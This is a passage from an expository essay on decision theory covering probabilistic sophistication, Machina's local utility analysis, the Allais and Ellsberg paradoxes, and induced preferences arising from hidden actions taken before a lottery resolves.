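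An agent is *probabilistically sophisticated* if it ranks acts only by the lotteries they yield under a single probability measure, and prefers lotteries that shift probability towards better outcomes. Expected-utility maximisers are a special case.

### Strengthening the postulate about bets

Machina and Schmeidler drop P2, Savage's version of the sure-thing principle, and replace P4 with a stronger postulate, P4*. Savage's P4 requires that the size of the prize not affect which event an agent bets on. P4* also requires that this choice not depend on what the agent gets if neither event happens.

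Suppose a football fan would rather have $100 on a home win and nothing on an away win than the reverse, with a draw paying $20 either way. Under P4*, she must still want the larger prize on the home win if the two prizes are $10 and $1, and if a draw pays $1 million. In symbols, if events A and B do not overlap, and x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then for any acts h and h′:

(x on A, y on B, h elsewhere) ≽ (y on A, x on B, h elsewhere)

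if and only if

(x′ on A, y′ on B, h′ elsewhere) ≽ (y′ on A, x′ on B, h′ elsewhere)

Anyone who satisfies P2 and P4 also satisfies P4*. We can use P2 to replace h with a constant, P4 to change the prizes, and P2 again to replace the constant with h′. The reverse does not hold when there are three or more outcomes. P4* only restricts an agent's preferences about swapping two outcomes between two events. Going from A to B in Allais's table is not a swap, because it replaces two prizes of $1 million with $5 million and nothing. Allais's choices therefore violate P2 without violating P4*.

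The proof begins as Savage's does, by using bets to rank events by likelihood. The ranking of two events A and B must not change when we add another event D to both. Savage needed P2 for this step, but P4* is enough. Extending both bets to cover D only changes what the agent gets outside A and B, and under P4* that doesn't affect which bet the agent prefers. If A and B overlap, we can treat the shared part in the same way. P6 then yields a unique probability measure that represents the ranking, as in Savage's proof.

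These probabilities fit every bet with two outcomes. *Cumulative dominance and probabilistic sophistication* (Sarin and Wakker, 2000) emphasises that this isn't enough for probabilistic sophistication when there are more outcomes. Imagine a fan who is indifferent about which of the three results a single prize depends on, so we infer a probability of 1/3 for each. When there is a gold medal and a silver medal to be won, however, he insists on having the gold on a home win, a preference that his bets on single prizes don't reveal.

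P4* rules out this fan's preferences. If A and B are equally likely, the agent must be indifferent to swapping the outcomes on A and B, whatever it gets elsewhere. So with silver on a draw, the fan would have to be indifferent to whether the gold is on a home win or an away win. By cutting events into smaller pieces and swapping outcomes between equally likely pieces, we can turn any act into any other act that yields the same lottery. The agent is indifferent to each swap, so it must be indifferent between the two acts.

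We can now treat the ranking of acts as a ranking of lotteries. Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*, states the resulting theorem for acts with finitely many outcomes. An agent satisfies P1, P3, P4*, P5 and P6 if and only if

f ≽ g exactly when V(lottery yielded by f) ≥ V(lottery yielded by g)

for a unique probability measure that can divide any event in any proportion, and a function V that changes continuously as we mix lotteries and rises whenever probability moves to better outcomes. V is only ordinal. This is much less than Savage's observer gets, since the scale on which we measured Bangkok against Cardiff and Amsterdam has gone.

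Dropping expected utility does nothing to solve the problem of the traveller who bets in dollars but spends euros. Her choices can satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and therefore P4*, so an observer can still infer the wrong probabilities.

### Other routes to the same probabilities

P4* is weaker than P2 and P4 together, but it requires the agent to ignore what happens in other states when comparing some acts. Grant, Özsoy and Polak (2008), in *Probabilistic sophistication and stochastic monotonicity in the Savage framework*, object that this requirement resembles the separability in P2. They obtain probabilistic sophistication from Savage's original P4 and a weakened form of P2.

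Sarin and Wakker keep P2 only for acts with two outcomes and add *cumulative dominance*. This condition requires the agent to like act f at least as much as act g if, for every outcome x, the agent thinks f is at least as likely as g to give x or something better. Adding it makes the proof very short. They acknowledge the objection that the condition is close to the conclusion, but reply that an axiom should be easy to understand and to test against choices, and that a difficult proof is no advantage.

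Machina and Schmeidler published another version in 1995, using a framework due to Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann. Its acts assign a lottery, instead of a definite outcome, to each state. The observer can therefore use lotteries with known chances to measure beliefs, and needs only finitely many states. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, set out the main condition, the *replacement axiom*. Say that the worst outcome is nothing and the best is $100, and our fan is indifferent between these two acts:

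- $100 on a home win, and nothing on an away win or a draw
- a 70% chance of $100 on either a home win or an away win, and nothing on a draw

We conclude that she gives the home side a 70% chance of winning if the match isn't drawn. The axiom requires her to use the same 70% for any other pair of lotteries. Whatever she gets on a draw, she must be indifferent between receiving lottery P on a home win and Q on an away win, and receiving the mixture 0.7P + 0.3Q in both cases.

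Karni and Vierø use this framework to study agents that discover new outcomes. Under further axioms linking the agent's rankings before and after the discovery, the probabilities of the old states keep the same ratios to one another. The planner who had not thought of tsunamis could therefore revise their beliefs in this way without maximising expected utility. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023), Neth argues that the standard theorems for measuring subjective probabilities assume too much rationality, and proposes one for partly irrational agents.

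### A different utility function for every lottery

Machina had shown in 1982 that much of expected utility theory still works if V is only smooth, meaning that small changes in the probabilities have approximately linear effects. The idea, which Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, explains, is the one we use when we treat a small patch of the Earth as flat. For each lottery P there is a *local utility function* U(x; P), which is the rate at which V rises as we add probability to outcome x. If Q is a lottery close to P, with probabilities q(x) instead of p(x), then

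V(Q) − V(P) ≈ Σ U(x; P)·[q(x) − p(x)]

The agent therefore ranks small changes from P the way an expected-utility maximiser with utility function U(x; P) would. An expected-utility maximiser has the same local utility function at every P.

For the agent who made Allais's choices, let w be the chance of winning anything under P. Differentiating V gives local utilities of 0 for winning nothing, 1 + w for $1 million and 1.15 + w for $5 million.

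| | Near A (w = 1) | Near D (w = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Local utility of nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Local utility of $1 million | 2 | 1.10 |
| Local utility of $5 million | 2.15 | 1.25 |
| Extra points of $5 million needed to accept one more point of nothing | 13.3 | 7.3 |

The last row gives the slope of the agent's indifference curves in the probability triangle, with nothing as the worst outcome and $5 million as the best. Going from A to B, or from C to D, raises the chance of $5 million by ten percentage points and the chance of getting nothing by one. Near A, that increase in the chance of $5 million is too small to compensate the agent for the added risk of getting nothing, while near D it is more than enough. An observer who measured utility near A would therefore get a different utility curve from one who measured it near D, and both would be right about small changes around their own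 starting point.

We can still draw general conclusions from local utilities. An agent always likes shifts towards better outcomes if and only if every local utility function is increasing. It dislikes every increase in risk that leaves the average payoff unchanged if and only if every local utility function is concave. We can also recover the difference in V between two distant lotteries by adding up the effects of small steps along a path between them. Each local utility function is unique up to origin and unit, like an ordinary utility function.

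Machina also hypothesises that local utilities become more concave as lotteries get better. In the triangle, indifference curves then *fan out*, becoming steeper towards the top left. The better someone's prospects, the more cautious they are about what they get if they are unlucky. This explains Allais's pattern and several others. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of subjects preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair divides both chances of winning by four, so an expected-utility maximiser would not switch. Machina cites an experiment in which rats choosing between food gambles departed from expected utility in the same direction.

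The hypothesis also makes new predictions. Suppose you face a fixed loss with some probability, and consider the largest increase in that probability you would accept to make the loss a dollar smaller. Under expected utility, if the initial probability doubles, so does the increase you would accept. If your indifference curves fan out, the increase less than doubles.

### The fractile method

Fanning out causes trouble for anyone who tries to measure utility. We earlier constructed a utility curve for money by asking for the certainty equivalents of even chances. This is called the *fractile method*, and it works with any reference probability p, not just 1/2. We again set u($0) = 0 and u(M) = 1, and ask for three sums:

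1. The certainty equivalent of a chance p of M, and otherwise nothing. This sum, c₁, has utility p.
2. The certainty equivalent of a chance p of c₁, and otherwise nothing. Its utility is p².
3. The certainty equivalent of a chance p of M, and otherwise c₁. Its utility is p + (1 − p)p.

With p = 1/4, for example, the utilities are 1/4, 1/16 and 7/16. For an expected-utility maximiser, every value of p gives points on the same curve.

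For other agents it need not. Take one that adds the average payoff in dollars to half the square of the average square root of the payoff:

V(P) = Σ p(x)·x + ½[Σ p(x)·√x]²

A sure sum c has a V of 1.5c, so we find any lottery's certainty equivalent by dividing its V by 1.5. With M = $100, an even chance of M has a V of 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 and a certainty equivalent of $41.67. Continuing in this way gives the following sums:

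| Utility assigned | Sum found with p = 1/2 | Sum found with another p |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $17.36 | $18.75 (p = 1/4) |
| 3/4 | $69.79 | $68.75 (p = 3/4) |

At both utility levels, the higher reference probability gives a smaller sum, so its utility curve is higher. The agent's answers all fit a single ranking of lotteries, but the curves differ because no single utility function underlies that ranking.

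Uday Karmarkar found this pattern in actual subjects in 1974. He had only four subjects, but the curves of three rose markedly with every increase in the reference probability. The fourth subject's curves for 3/4 and 9/10 were both above the curve for 1/2 but crossed each other. Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville later obtained weaker results. Most of their subjects had a lower curve for 1/4 than for 1/2, as fanning out predicts, at least around the point where the curve reaches a utility of 1/4. But their curves for 3/4 were above the curve for 1/2 as often as below it. The evidence against a single utility curve is therefore stronger for low reference probabilities than for high ones. An analyst who asks only about even chances will not see that the curves disagree and may mistake the resulting curve for the person's utility function.

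### Are the violations mistakes?

Defenders of expected utility can reply that people who choose as Allais predicted have made a mistake, and that an observer should wait until they have corrected it. The best-known example is Savage, who made the usual choices when Allais gave him the problem with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. He later realised that his decision would make no difference if one of tickets 12 to 100 came up. On the other eleven tickets, both choices were between $500,000 for sure and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. Since he preferred the sure sum, he switched from D to C. He wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he still felt drawn to his original choices, but that in changing his mind he had "corrected an error".

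If everyone reacted like this, we could say that choices reveal a utility function once people have thought them through. Studies by Kenneth MacCrimmon, by Herbert Moskowitz, and by Paul Slovic and Tversky tested this by showing subjects written arguments for and against the expected-utility choices. Machina reports that none of them found a predominant net movement towards expected utility.

MacCrimmon's results were the most favourable to Savage. About 60% of his subjects' choices conformed to independence at first, and this rose to 75% in later interviews. But when subjects chose between written arguments for and against expected utility, only 20% in one experiment and 50% in another chose the argument for it. MacCrimmon repeatedly told subjects that there was no right answer. But he believed in using the postulates to train decision makers, and Slovic and Tversky suspected that this belief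 had influenced the interviews.

These experiments show that an observer cannot expect people to stop violating the sure-thing principle once they understand the argument for it. The experiments don't settle whether people ought to obey the principle. Other critics say that agents who violate independence can be exploited through a series of trades, but that argument concerns choices made over time.

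### Ellsberg's urns: no probabilities either

Some choices rule out the probability measure as well as the utility function. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg describes two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. You don't know how many balls in Urn I are red. Urn II has 50 of each colour. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn. Ellsberg warns that this alone does not show that they give red a probability of 1/2 in both, since someone who judged bets only by their worst outcomes would be indifferent too. When asked which urn they would rather draw from, most prefer Urn II whether they are betting on red or black. If these choices revealed probabilities, both red and black would be more likely in Urn II than in Urn I, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 1 for each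 urn.

A nonlinear V does not change how a probabilistically sophisticated agent ranks these bets. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so the agent always prefers the one with the higher chance of $100.

Ellsberg's second example has a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | Nothing | Nothing |
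| II | Nothing | $100 | Nothing |
| III | $100 | Nothing | $100 |
| IV | Nothing | $100 | $100 |

People often choose I over II and IV over III. The first choice would imply that they think red is more likely than black, and the second that they think black is more likely than red. This violates P4* directly, because both choices are between having the $100 on red and having it on black, and people's preference changes with what yellow pays.

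Ellsberg's evidence was informal and came mostly from asking people what they would do, though he notes that an almost identical experiment by John Chipman strongly supported his findings. Some of the economists he asked, including Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms. Others violated them and, after thinking it over, decided they wanted to keep doing so. Savage was one of these when Ellsberg last tested him, although reflection had brought him back to his theory after Allais's problem.

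Ellsberg attributes the pattern to *ambiguity*, by which he means that people's information about the chances may be scanty, unreliable or conflicting. They may judge red and black equally likely in Urn I and still have little confidence in that judgement. If they first draw a small sample from Urn I, such as two red balls and two black, they become somewhat less reluctant to bet on it, but most still prefer Urn II.

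Even these people seem to have definite beliefs about some events. In the three-colour urn, their bets may show that they give red a probability of about 1/3 and "black or yellow" about 2/3. Kopylov proves that an observer can recover probabilities for only such events. He applies versions of Machina and Schmeidler's axioms only to a collection of "risky" events, and derives a unique probability measure on that collection and a ranking of the lotteries that measure produces.

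The collection may include two events but not their overlap. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls in four colours, and you know only that 60 are blue or green and that 60 are blue or yellow. You have a probability for "blue or green" and for "blue or yellow", but not for blue, their overlap. Kopylov's theorem allows for this but requires infinitely many risky events, which a series of coin tosses could supply.

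The observer can use the agent's choices to identify which events are risky, instead of deciding in advance. Jiankang Zhang defines an event as risky if the sure-thing principle holds for it and its complement. Yellow fails this test in Ellsberg's urn because changing its payoff reverses the preference between red and black. The test also excludes events on which people choose as Allais predicted. Larry Epstein and Zhang proposed a weaker test, based on P4*, that includes these events, and Kopylov uses it to recover the probabilities of agents who are not expected-utility maximisers. His theorem does not restrict their choices involving the remaining, ambiguous events.

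## Induced preferences: why late resolution makes an expected-utility maximiser violate independence

The agents in the last section violated the independence axiom because their ranking of lotteries was not linear in the probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser can also have such a ranking if it has to take a hidden action before the lottery resolves. Economists call this ranking an *induced preference*.

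### A trip with the wrong equipment

Suppose you have won a holiday, which will be either a ski trip or a beach trip. You have to buy your equipment before you find out which, and you can afford only one set. Either trip is worth 10 to you with the right equipment and 4 with the wrong equipment. Let p be the chance of the ski trip. Ski equipment gives you an expected utility of 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p, and beach equipment gives you 10 − 6p. You buy whichever set is better, so the lottery is worth

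V(p) = max(4 + 6p, 10 − 6p) = 7 + 6|p − 1/2|

| Chance of skiing | With ski equipment | With beach equipment | Late resolution, V(p) | Early resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 3/4 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

An observer who sees only your choices among holidays learns that you are indifferent between a sure ski trip and a sure beach trip, but prefer either to a coin toss between them. No utility function over the two trips fits these choices, because your indifference requires u(ski) = u(beach), and then every mixture of the trips must have the same expected utility. The choices violate independence, which requires you to stay indifferent when we mix each sure trip half and half with the beach trip. One of these mixtures is the late coin toss, worth 7, while the other is still a sure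 beach trip, worth 10.

If the coin lands before you go shopping, you always buy the right equipment, and the toss is worth 10. If it lands afterwards, you have the wrong equipment half the time, and the toss is worth 3 less. Although you have done nothing irrational, an observer who doesn't know about the equipment will attribute the difference to your attitude to chance.

The observer may not notice anything wrong. If every lottery on offer gives skiing at least an even chance, you always buy ski equipment, and your choices fit u(ski) = 10 and u(beach) = 4. If every lottery gives skiing at most an even chance, your choices fit u(ski) = 4 and u(beach) = 10. Two observers who each saw one of these sets of choices could therefore both conclude that you maximise expected utility but disagree about which trip you prefer, because each has measured your utility function given the equipment you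 were going to buy.

### The general formula

Let pᵢ be the chance of outcome xᵢ, and let a be the hidden action, which the agent takes before the draw. The value of a lottery that resolves late is

V(p) = maxₐ Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ, a)

Mossin (1969) raised this idea in *A Note on Uncertainty and Preferences in a Temporal Context*. In 1972, Drèze and Modigliani studied consumers who must decide how much to save under uncertainty, and Spence and Zeckhauser looked at how such decisions affect the choice of lotteries. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Temporal von Neumann–Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*, studied how an agent's underlying preferences relate in general to the preferences they induce, and how to approximate the induced preferences. The formula above is the model in Machina (1984), *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*.

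The hidden action can be any decision the observer does not see. Ergin and Sarver mention buying durable goods that suit a richer or poorer future, and mentally preparing for what may happen. In one of their examples, a family must choose a house before it learns which school has accepted its child. The child prefers one of the schools wherever the family lives, but the family still wants to hear early so that it can buy a house near the school that accepts the child.

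### Saving before next year's income is known

The worker who may get a promotion earns $40,000 this year and has an even chance of earning $40,000 or $80,000 next year. She can save or borrow without interest. If she spends c thousand dollars in a year, her utility for that year is −(100 − c)², so each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. Her total utility is the sum for the two years.

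If the news comes late, she does best to spend $50,000 this year, half of what she expects to earn over both years. That leaves $30,000 or $70,000 for next year, and her expected utility is −2,500 − ½(4,900 + 900) = −5,400. If the news comes early, she can spend $40,000 in both years without the promotion and $60,000 in both years with it. Her utility is then −7,200 or −3,200, which averages −5,200. She values the late gamble the same as a sure income of about $56,100 next year, and the early gamble the same as about $58,000. An observer who asks for her certainty equivalent will therefore get different answers depending on when she expects to hear.

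For a general lottery over next year's income, with mean m and variance s² in thousands of dollars, the two values are

late: −½(160 − m)² − s²

early: −½(160 − m)² − ½s²

Learning the outcome late doubles the utility a worker loses to variance, because they have to absorb the whole gain or loss in the second year instead of spreading it over both years.

Her late choices violate independence. She is indifferent between the late gamble and a sure $56,100, but not once each is mixed half and half with a sure $80,000. The gamble becomes a 25% chance of $40,000 and a 75% chance of $80,000, which is worth −4,350. The sure sum becomes an even chance of $56,100 or $80,000, which is worth about −4,372, so she prefers the mixture that contains the gamble. The better her prospects, the more she spends this year and the more she will need next year's income. Each extra dollar of that income is then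 worth more to her, but the curvature of her utility function does not change, so she is less cautious about next year's income.

### Why V is convex

Take any two lotteries P and Q and form the late mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Let a be the best action for R, and write EU(P, a) for the expected utility of P when the agent takes action a. For a fixed action, expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so

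V(R) = λEU(P, a) + (1 − λ)EU(Q, a) ≤ λV(P) + (1 − λ)V(Q)

The inequality holds because a may not be the best action for P or for Q. V is therefore *convex* in the probabilities, meaning that a mixture is worth at most the weighted average of its components.

The right-hand side is what the mixture would be worth if the agent learned whether it faced P or Q before acting, so the gap between the two sides is the value of that information. For the coin toss between the two trips, the gap is 10 − 7 = 3.

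The two sides are equal exactly when some action is best for both P and Q. So V is linear over a range of lotteries when one action is best for all of them, as when every lottery gives skiing at least an even chance. Conversely, if V is linear over the range, the best action for a lottery in the middle must also be best for all the others, or some mixture would be worth less than the average of its components.

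If the action doesn't interact with the outcome, so that u(x, a) = f(x) + g(a), the same action is best for every lottery. What you have for lunch today probably makes no difference to how much you enjoy a ski trip in March. The usual argument for independence assumes that all your other decisions are like this.

Hidden actions can leave independence intact even when V is not linear. Suppose you decide how much effort to put into staying healthy, and good health makes every outcome better in the same proportion. You then rank late lotteries in the same order at every level of effort, so the induced ranking satisfies independence. Your choices reveal the hidden effort only through your preference for early news, which lets you match your effort to what you stand to gain from good health. According to Ergin and Sarver, the preferences that Kreps and Porteus described fit this special case when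 the agent likes early resolution, while Machina's model allows actions that change the ranking.

When all uncertainty resolves early, the agent can choose the best action for each outcome, so the lottery is worth Σ pᵢ v(xᵢ), where v(x) is the utility of x with the best action for x. This value is linear in the probabilities, so the same agent that violates independence among late lotteries should satisfy it among early ones.

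### From a convex V back to hidden actions

Conversely, if an agent ranks lotteries by a continuous convex V, some set of hidden actions could have produced that ranking.

To see why, we can draw V as a surface above the probability triangle. Because V is convex, at any lottery inside the triangle we can lay a flat sheet that touches the surface there and lies on or below it everywhere else. The sheet's height above a lottery p is Σ pᵢ uᵢ, where uᵢ is its height above the corner at which outcome i is certain. We can therefore read each sheet as the expected utility of lotteries under one hidden action, with uᵢ as the utility of outcome i. At each point inside the triangle, the height of the highest sheet equals V. At the edges, the surface may be too steep for a sheet to touch it, but sheets that touch it nearby come as close as we like. The same argument works with any finite number of outcomes.

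For the two trips, the sheets are the lines 4 + 6p and 10 − 6p. A more interesting case is the agent in the last section that made Allais's choices. The only term of its V that is not linear in the probabilities is ½w², where w is the chance of winning anything, and this term makes V convex. Suppose that before the draw the agent chooses how far to prepare for being rich, at some level a between 0 and 1. Preparing costs a²/2 whatever happens, and adds a to the utility of winning either prize. The agent's expected utility is

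(chance of $1m) + 1.15 × (chance of $5m) + aw − a²/2

The best level is a = w. The last two terms then sum to ½w², which gives the agent's V. So an expected-utility maximiser who faced this decision would rank every late lottery exactly as our agent does.

| | Utility when fully prepared (a = 1, best for A) | Utility when barely prepared (a = 0.10, best for D) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 | −0.005 |
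| $1 million | 1.5 | 1.095 |
| $5 million | 1.65 | 1.245 |

The differences within each column match those between the local utilities we calculated earlier. The local utility function at a lottery is the agent's utility function given what it would do while waiting for that lottery to resolve. The agent we used to illustrate the fractile method also has a convex V, so its conflicting utility curves could have come from hidden planning.

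An observer can't identify the hidden actions from the choices. If you could also buy equipment that was useless on either trip, you would never buy it, and V would be the same. The observer also sees only the ranking, and many functions represent the same ranking. V² puts the trips in the same order as V and is also convex, but its graph is curved, so it would take infinitely many hidden actions to produce it instead of two. Machina concluded that a ranking alone is not enough to recover the hidden utilities. Manea (2008), in *Unique induced preference representations*, shows that it is enough if we consider only sets of actions in which no action is redundant, no two actions lead to the same ranking of lotteries and no action removes all risk. This excludes the set behind V², where infinitely many of the actions lead to the same ranking of lotteries, by the chance of skiing. But the observer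 can't check from the choices that these restrictions hold, and has to assume that they do.

### Liking a mixture better than its parts

Hidden planning is a testable explanation. It implies that a late mixture is worth no more than the weighted average of its components, and so no more than the better of them. If someone strictly prefers a late mixture to both of its components, hidden planning alone cannot be the reason. An observer can apply this test without knowing anything about the hidden actions, and the result doesn't depend on which function represents the ranking.

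Some agents do fail this condition, because they prefer a mixture to either of the lotteries it combines. Suppose you will have the right equipment for either trip, but you don't know whether you will be in the mood for snow or for sun. A trip is worth 10 if it suits your mood and 4 if it doesn't. You are cautious and judge each lottery by the less favourable mood. A lottery is then worth the smaller of 4 + 6p and 10 − 6p, whereas in the earlier example it was worth the larger. Each sure trip is worth 4 and the coin toss is worth 7, so you prefer the toss to both. In *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, Cerreia-Vioglio (2009) proves that a liking for mixtures corresponds in general to this kind of pessimism, in which the agent is unsure how it values the outcomes or what its future tastes will be.

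Passing the test doesn't show that hidden planning is at work, or even that it could be. An agent whose indifference curves in the triangle are straight lines fanning out from a point outside it never strictly prefers a mixture to both components, but no convex V can have these curves. If a point on one line is joined to a point on a better line that is further from the centre of the fan, the midpoint is more than halfway, in angle, from the first line to the second. If V is convex, the midpoint can gain at most half of the difference in value. But between lines that are very close together, value must rise almost in proportion to the angle, so the midpoint would gain more than half. Straight indifference curves are compatible with hidden planning only if they are parallel, and then the ranking satisfies independence.

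To detect convexity itself, the observer must measure value with something outside the lottery. Sarver (2018), in *Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences*, uses present consumption. Under his main axiom, giving up some consumption now to raise the chance of a better future outcome is more attractive the higher that chance already is. For example, a worker would put in more effort to raise her chance of promotion from 90% to 100% than from 10% to 20%. The axiom implies that the agent never strictly prefers a mixture to both of its components. It also leads to a formula in which the agent seems to choose its attitude to risk from a set of possible attitudes, and this hidden action may be purely mental.

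Some evidence suggests that people dislike mixtures. In experiments that Sarver cites, people will typically pay much less for an insurance policy with only a 50% chance of paying out after a loss than half what they would pay for full cover. We can treat such a policy as a mixture of being insured and being uninsured, so this is what we would expect if V were convex. Planning might contribute, since a family that is certain to be compensated can spend its savings, while one with a 50% chance of compensation has to keep them. But the answers alone don't show that anyone was thinking about savings.

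### Which Allais patterns can hidden planning produce?

Hidden planning can produce the Allais pattern. The agent prepares to be rich if it takes the sure $1 million, and it would regret having prepared if it won nothing, so it is cautious about lotteries close to A. It hardly prepares for lotteries close to D, so it has less to lose by taking a risk there. If it learned the result before preparing, the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million would be 0, 1.5 and 1.65. A and B would both be worth 1.5, and C and D would both be worth 0.165, so the agent would be indifferent in both choices, as independence allows.

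Hidden planning can equally well produce the opposite pattern. Suppose our saver's income next year will be $40,000, $60,000 or $80,000. When her prospects are close to a sure $40,000, she needs about 1.67 more percentage points of probability on $80,000 to accept one more point on $40,000. When they are close to a sure $80,000, she needs only 1.4. Better prospects make her less cautious, so her indifference curves get flatter towards the top of the triangle, whereas under Machina's fanning-out hypothesis they would get steeper. The direction depends on how the action changes the agent's utilities, and the general formula puts no limit on that. Anyone who explains Allais's results by hidden planning therefore has to say what people are planning.

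Whether hidden planning can explain a violation of independence also depends on when people would learn the lottery's outcome, so the timing has to be stated. If the draw takes place immediately and there is nothing to decide before it, the lottery counts as early. An expected-utility maximiser then satisfies independence, so hidden planning can't explain a violation.

The observer may still be able to recover the agent's beliefs. If every hidden action ranks the outcomes in the same order, shifting probability to a better outcome always raises V, and the agent is probabilistically sophisticated. The agent that prepares for wealth meets this condition, because it prefers $5 million to $1 million however well it has prepared. The two trips fail it because beach equipment makes the beach trip better and ski equipment makes the ski trip better. You are indifferent between the trips when each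 is certain, but if you already get the beach trip on tails, you would much rather have it on heads as well. These choices violate Savage's P3 as well as his P2.

### Do fully described outcomes restore independence?

The LessWrong post *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, by kilobug, makes a similar argument. kilobug prefers a trip to Ecuador to a new laptop, and the laptop to a trip to Iceland. Independence then requires kilobug to prefer a 50/50 lottery between Ecuador and the laptop to one between Ecuador and Iceland. But anyone who takes the second lottery knows they will travel, so they can ask for time off work, buy a backpack and apply for a passport before learning the destination. They also know they won't win a laptop, so they can buy one. kilobug concludes that a rational agent may prefer the second lottery and so violate independence.

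In a numerical example from the discussion, a grandmother may offer kilobug either a trip around the world, worth $2,000, or a driving licence, worth $1,850. The trip requires $100 of paperwork in advance. If the offers are certain, the trip is worth $1,900, which is more than the licence. If each offer has an even chance of coming through, the trip is worth $1,000 − $100 = $900 and the licence is worth $925. At a general chance q the values are 2,000q − 100 and 1,850q, so the preference switches when q falls below 2/3. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects switched in a similar way when their chances of winning were lower.

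Other users replied that kilobug had not described the outcomes fully. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, an outcome is a complete description of what happens to the agent, and "a trip to Ecuador" doesn't specify whether you have prepared for it. One user, benelliott, listed six outcomes: each of the three prizes, with and without preparation. Suppose you have prepared for a trip and would rather go to Iceland than receive a laptop and have your preparation wasted. Independence then requires you to prefer the lottery between Ecuador and Iceland, as kilobug wanted.

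This reply is correct about the agent. Our example has four full outcomes, since you can have either set of equipment on either trip, and you rank lotteries over these four by expected utility. A real mixture of your two sure trips would give you the ski trip with ski equipment on heads and the beach trip with beach equipment on tails. Only an early coin toss can do that, so the late toss is not a real mixture, though it looks like one.

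But the reply doesn't help an observer who sees only the trips, because they can't include the equipment in the outcomes. They still see a violation of independence and have to decide whether to attribute it to a hidden purchase or to the agent's attitude to chance.

kilobug also asked where the description should stop. If an outcome includes everything, then it includes knowing which lotteries were on offer. In that case no outcome ever occurs in two different choices, and independence has nothing to apply to. benelliott accepted this and compared the axiom to geometry, which is useful for desks even though no desk has a perfectly straight edge. In most cases, remembering what else you might have won makes little difference to how much you enjoy what you got. But if there is a long gap between choosing a lottery and learning its result, benelliott suggested, we should usually take account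 of the decisions you make in the gap.

This seems a sensible limit on what an outcome can include. Including the skis leaves the axiom testable, because someone could check whether you bought them. But if outcomes included your knowledge of the lottery you faced, any ranking would be consistent with the axiom.

The two sides also disagreed about the Allais paradox. kilobug thought a sure $24,000 (the prize in their version) was worth extra because it was certain. benelliott replied that the advantage of certainty would last only a few seconds, with nothing to decide in the meantime. kilobug answered that the problem doesn't specify when the winner gets paid. Both points are fair, so we can't tell whether subjects are violating independence unless we know when they think the lottery will resolve.

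In *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, Pope and Selten (2010) make a more radical version of kilobug's complaint. They argue that expected utility theory, even in versions that include time, neglects how an agent's knowledge changes between choosing and learning the outcome, and so leaves out both financial and emotional effects. Hidden actions can account for many of the financial effects, such as buying the wrong equipment, but hope and anxiety are harder to treat as decisions.

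### Giving up completeness instead

Kreps and Porteus's 1978 theory assumes that at each date the agent has a complete ranking that satisfies independence. Induced preferences are complete but may violate independence, so the theory cannot describe someone who has to buy equipment that the observer never sees. Kreps and Porteus raised this difficulty in their 1979 paper. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, suggest resolving it by keeping independence and giving up completeness.

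In a 2002 version of the paper, the agent's visible choices rest on a second ranking, which satisfies independence but leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked. This ranking can be represented by a set of utility functions. It places P at least as high as Q if and only if every function in the set gives P at least as high an expected utility. The agent still has to choose when the functions rank two lotteries differently, so its visible ranking is complete. The visible ranking must agree with the second ranking wherever the second ranking compares two lotteries, but is otherwise unconstrained. Kraus and Sagi prove that the visible value of a lottery is a non-decreasing function of its expected utilities under the functions in the set, and that this function need not be linear.

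Our V is one example, since it takes the largest of the expected utilities. In the case of the two trips, the set contains your utility functions with ski equipment and with beach equipment. These rank every pair of different lotteries over the trips in opposite orders, so independence doesn't constrain your preferences there. If you can also stay at home, which is worth 0 whatever you have bought, both functions rank either trip above staying at home. This ranking still holds when both options are mixed with any third lottery in the same proportion.

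The observer can recover the incomplete ranking from the agent's other choices, so the ranking is more than a convenient fiction. Kraus and Sagi assume that the agent never commits now to something it might later regret. It will therefore want to keep two options open if its utility functions rank them differently, and will be willing to give up an option that all of them rank lower. To recover the ranking, the observer has to see choices among *menus*, sets of options from which the agent will choose later. A single choice from a menu reveals much less. If the agent can also toss coins to decide, any one choice will maximise the expected utility of some function in the set or some average of them, so it takes several choices to show that the agent is not an expected-utility maximiser.

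Kraus and Sagi have in mind an agent that doesn't know what its tastes will be, rather than one that knows its tastes and has to buy skis. The mathematics covers both, but it doesn't apply when the agent's incomplete ranking of lotteries itself violates independence. Kraus and Sagi describe such an agent, which knows it will later rank lotteries by their mean minus A/2 times their variance, but knows only that A will lie between 1 and 2. Even if a gamble is at least as good as some sure sum for every such A, it may be worse for some A after we mix both with a much worse sum.

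This agent is less unusual than it sounds, because ranking lotteries by mean and variance can be an induced preference. If you have to guess the outcome and lose A/2 times the square of your error, your best guess is the mean, and your expected loss is A/2 times the variance. Kraus and Sagi's approach can therefore handle an agent with one known planning problem, but it may fail for an agent that doesn't yet know how much it will lose from a given planning mistake.

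## Preferences about when uncertainty resolves

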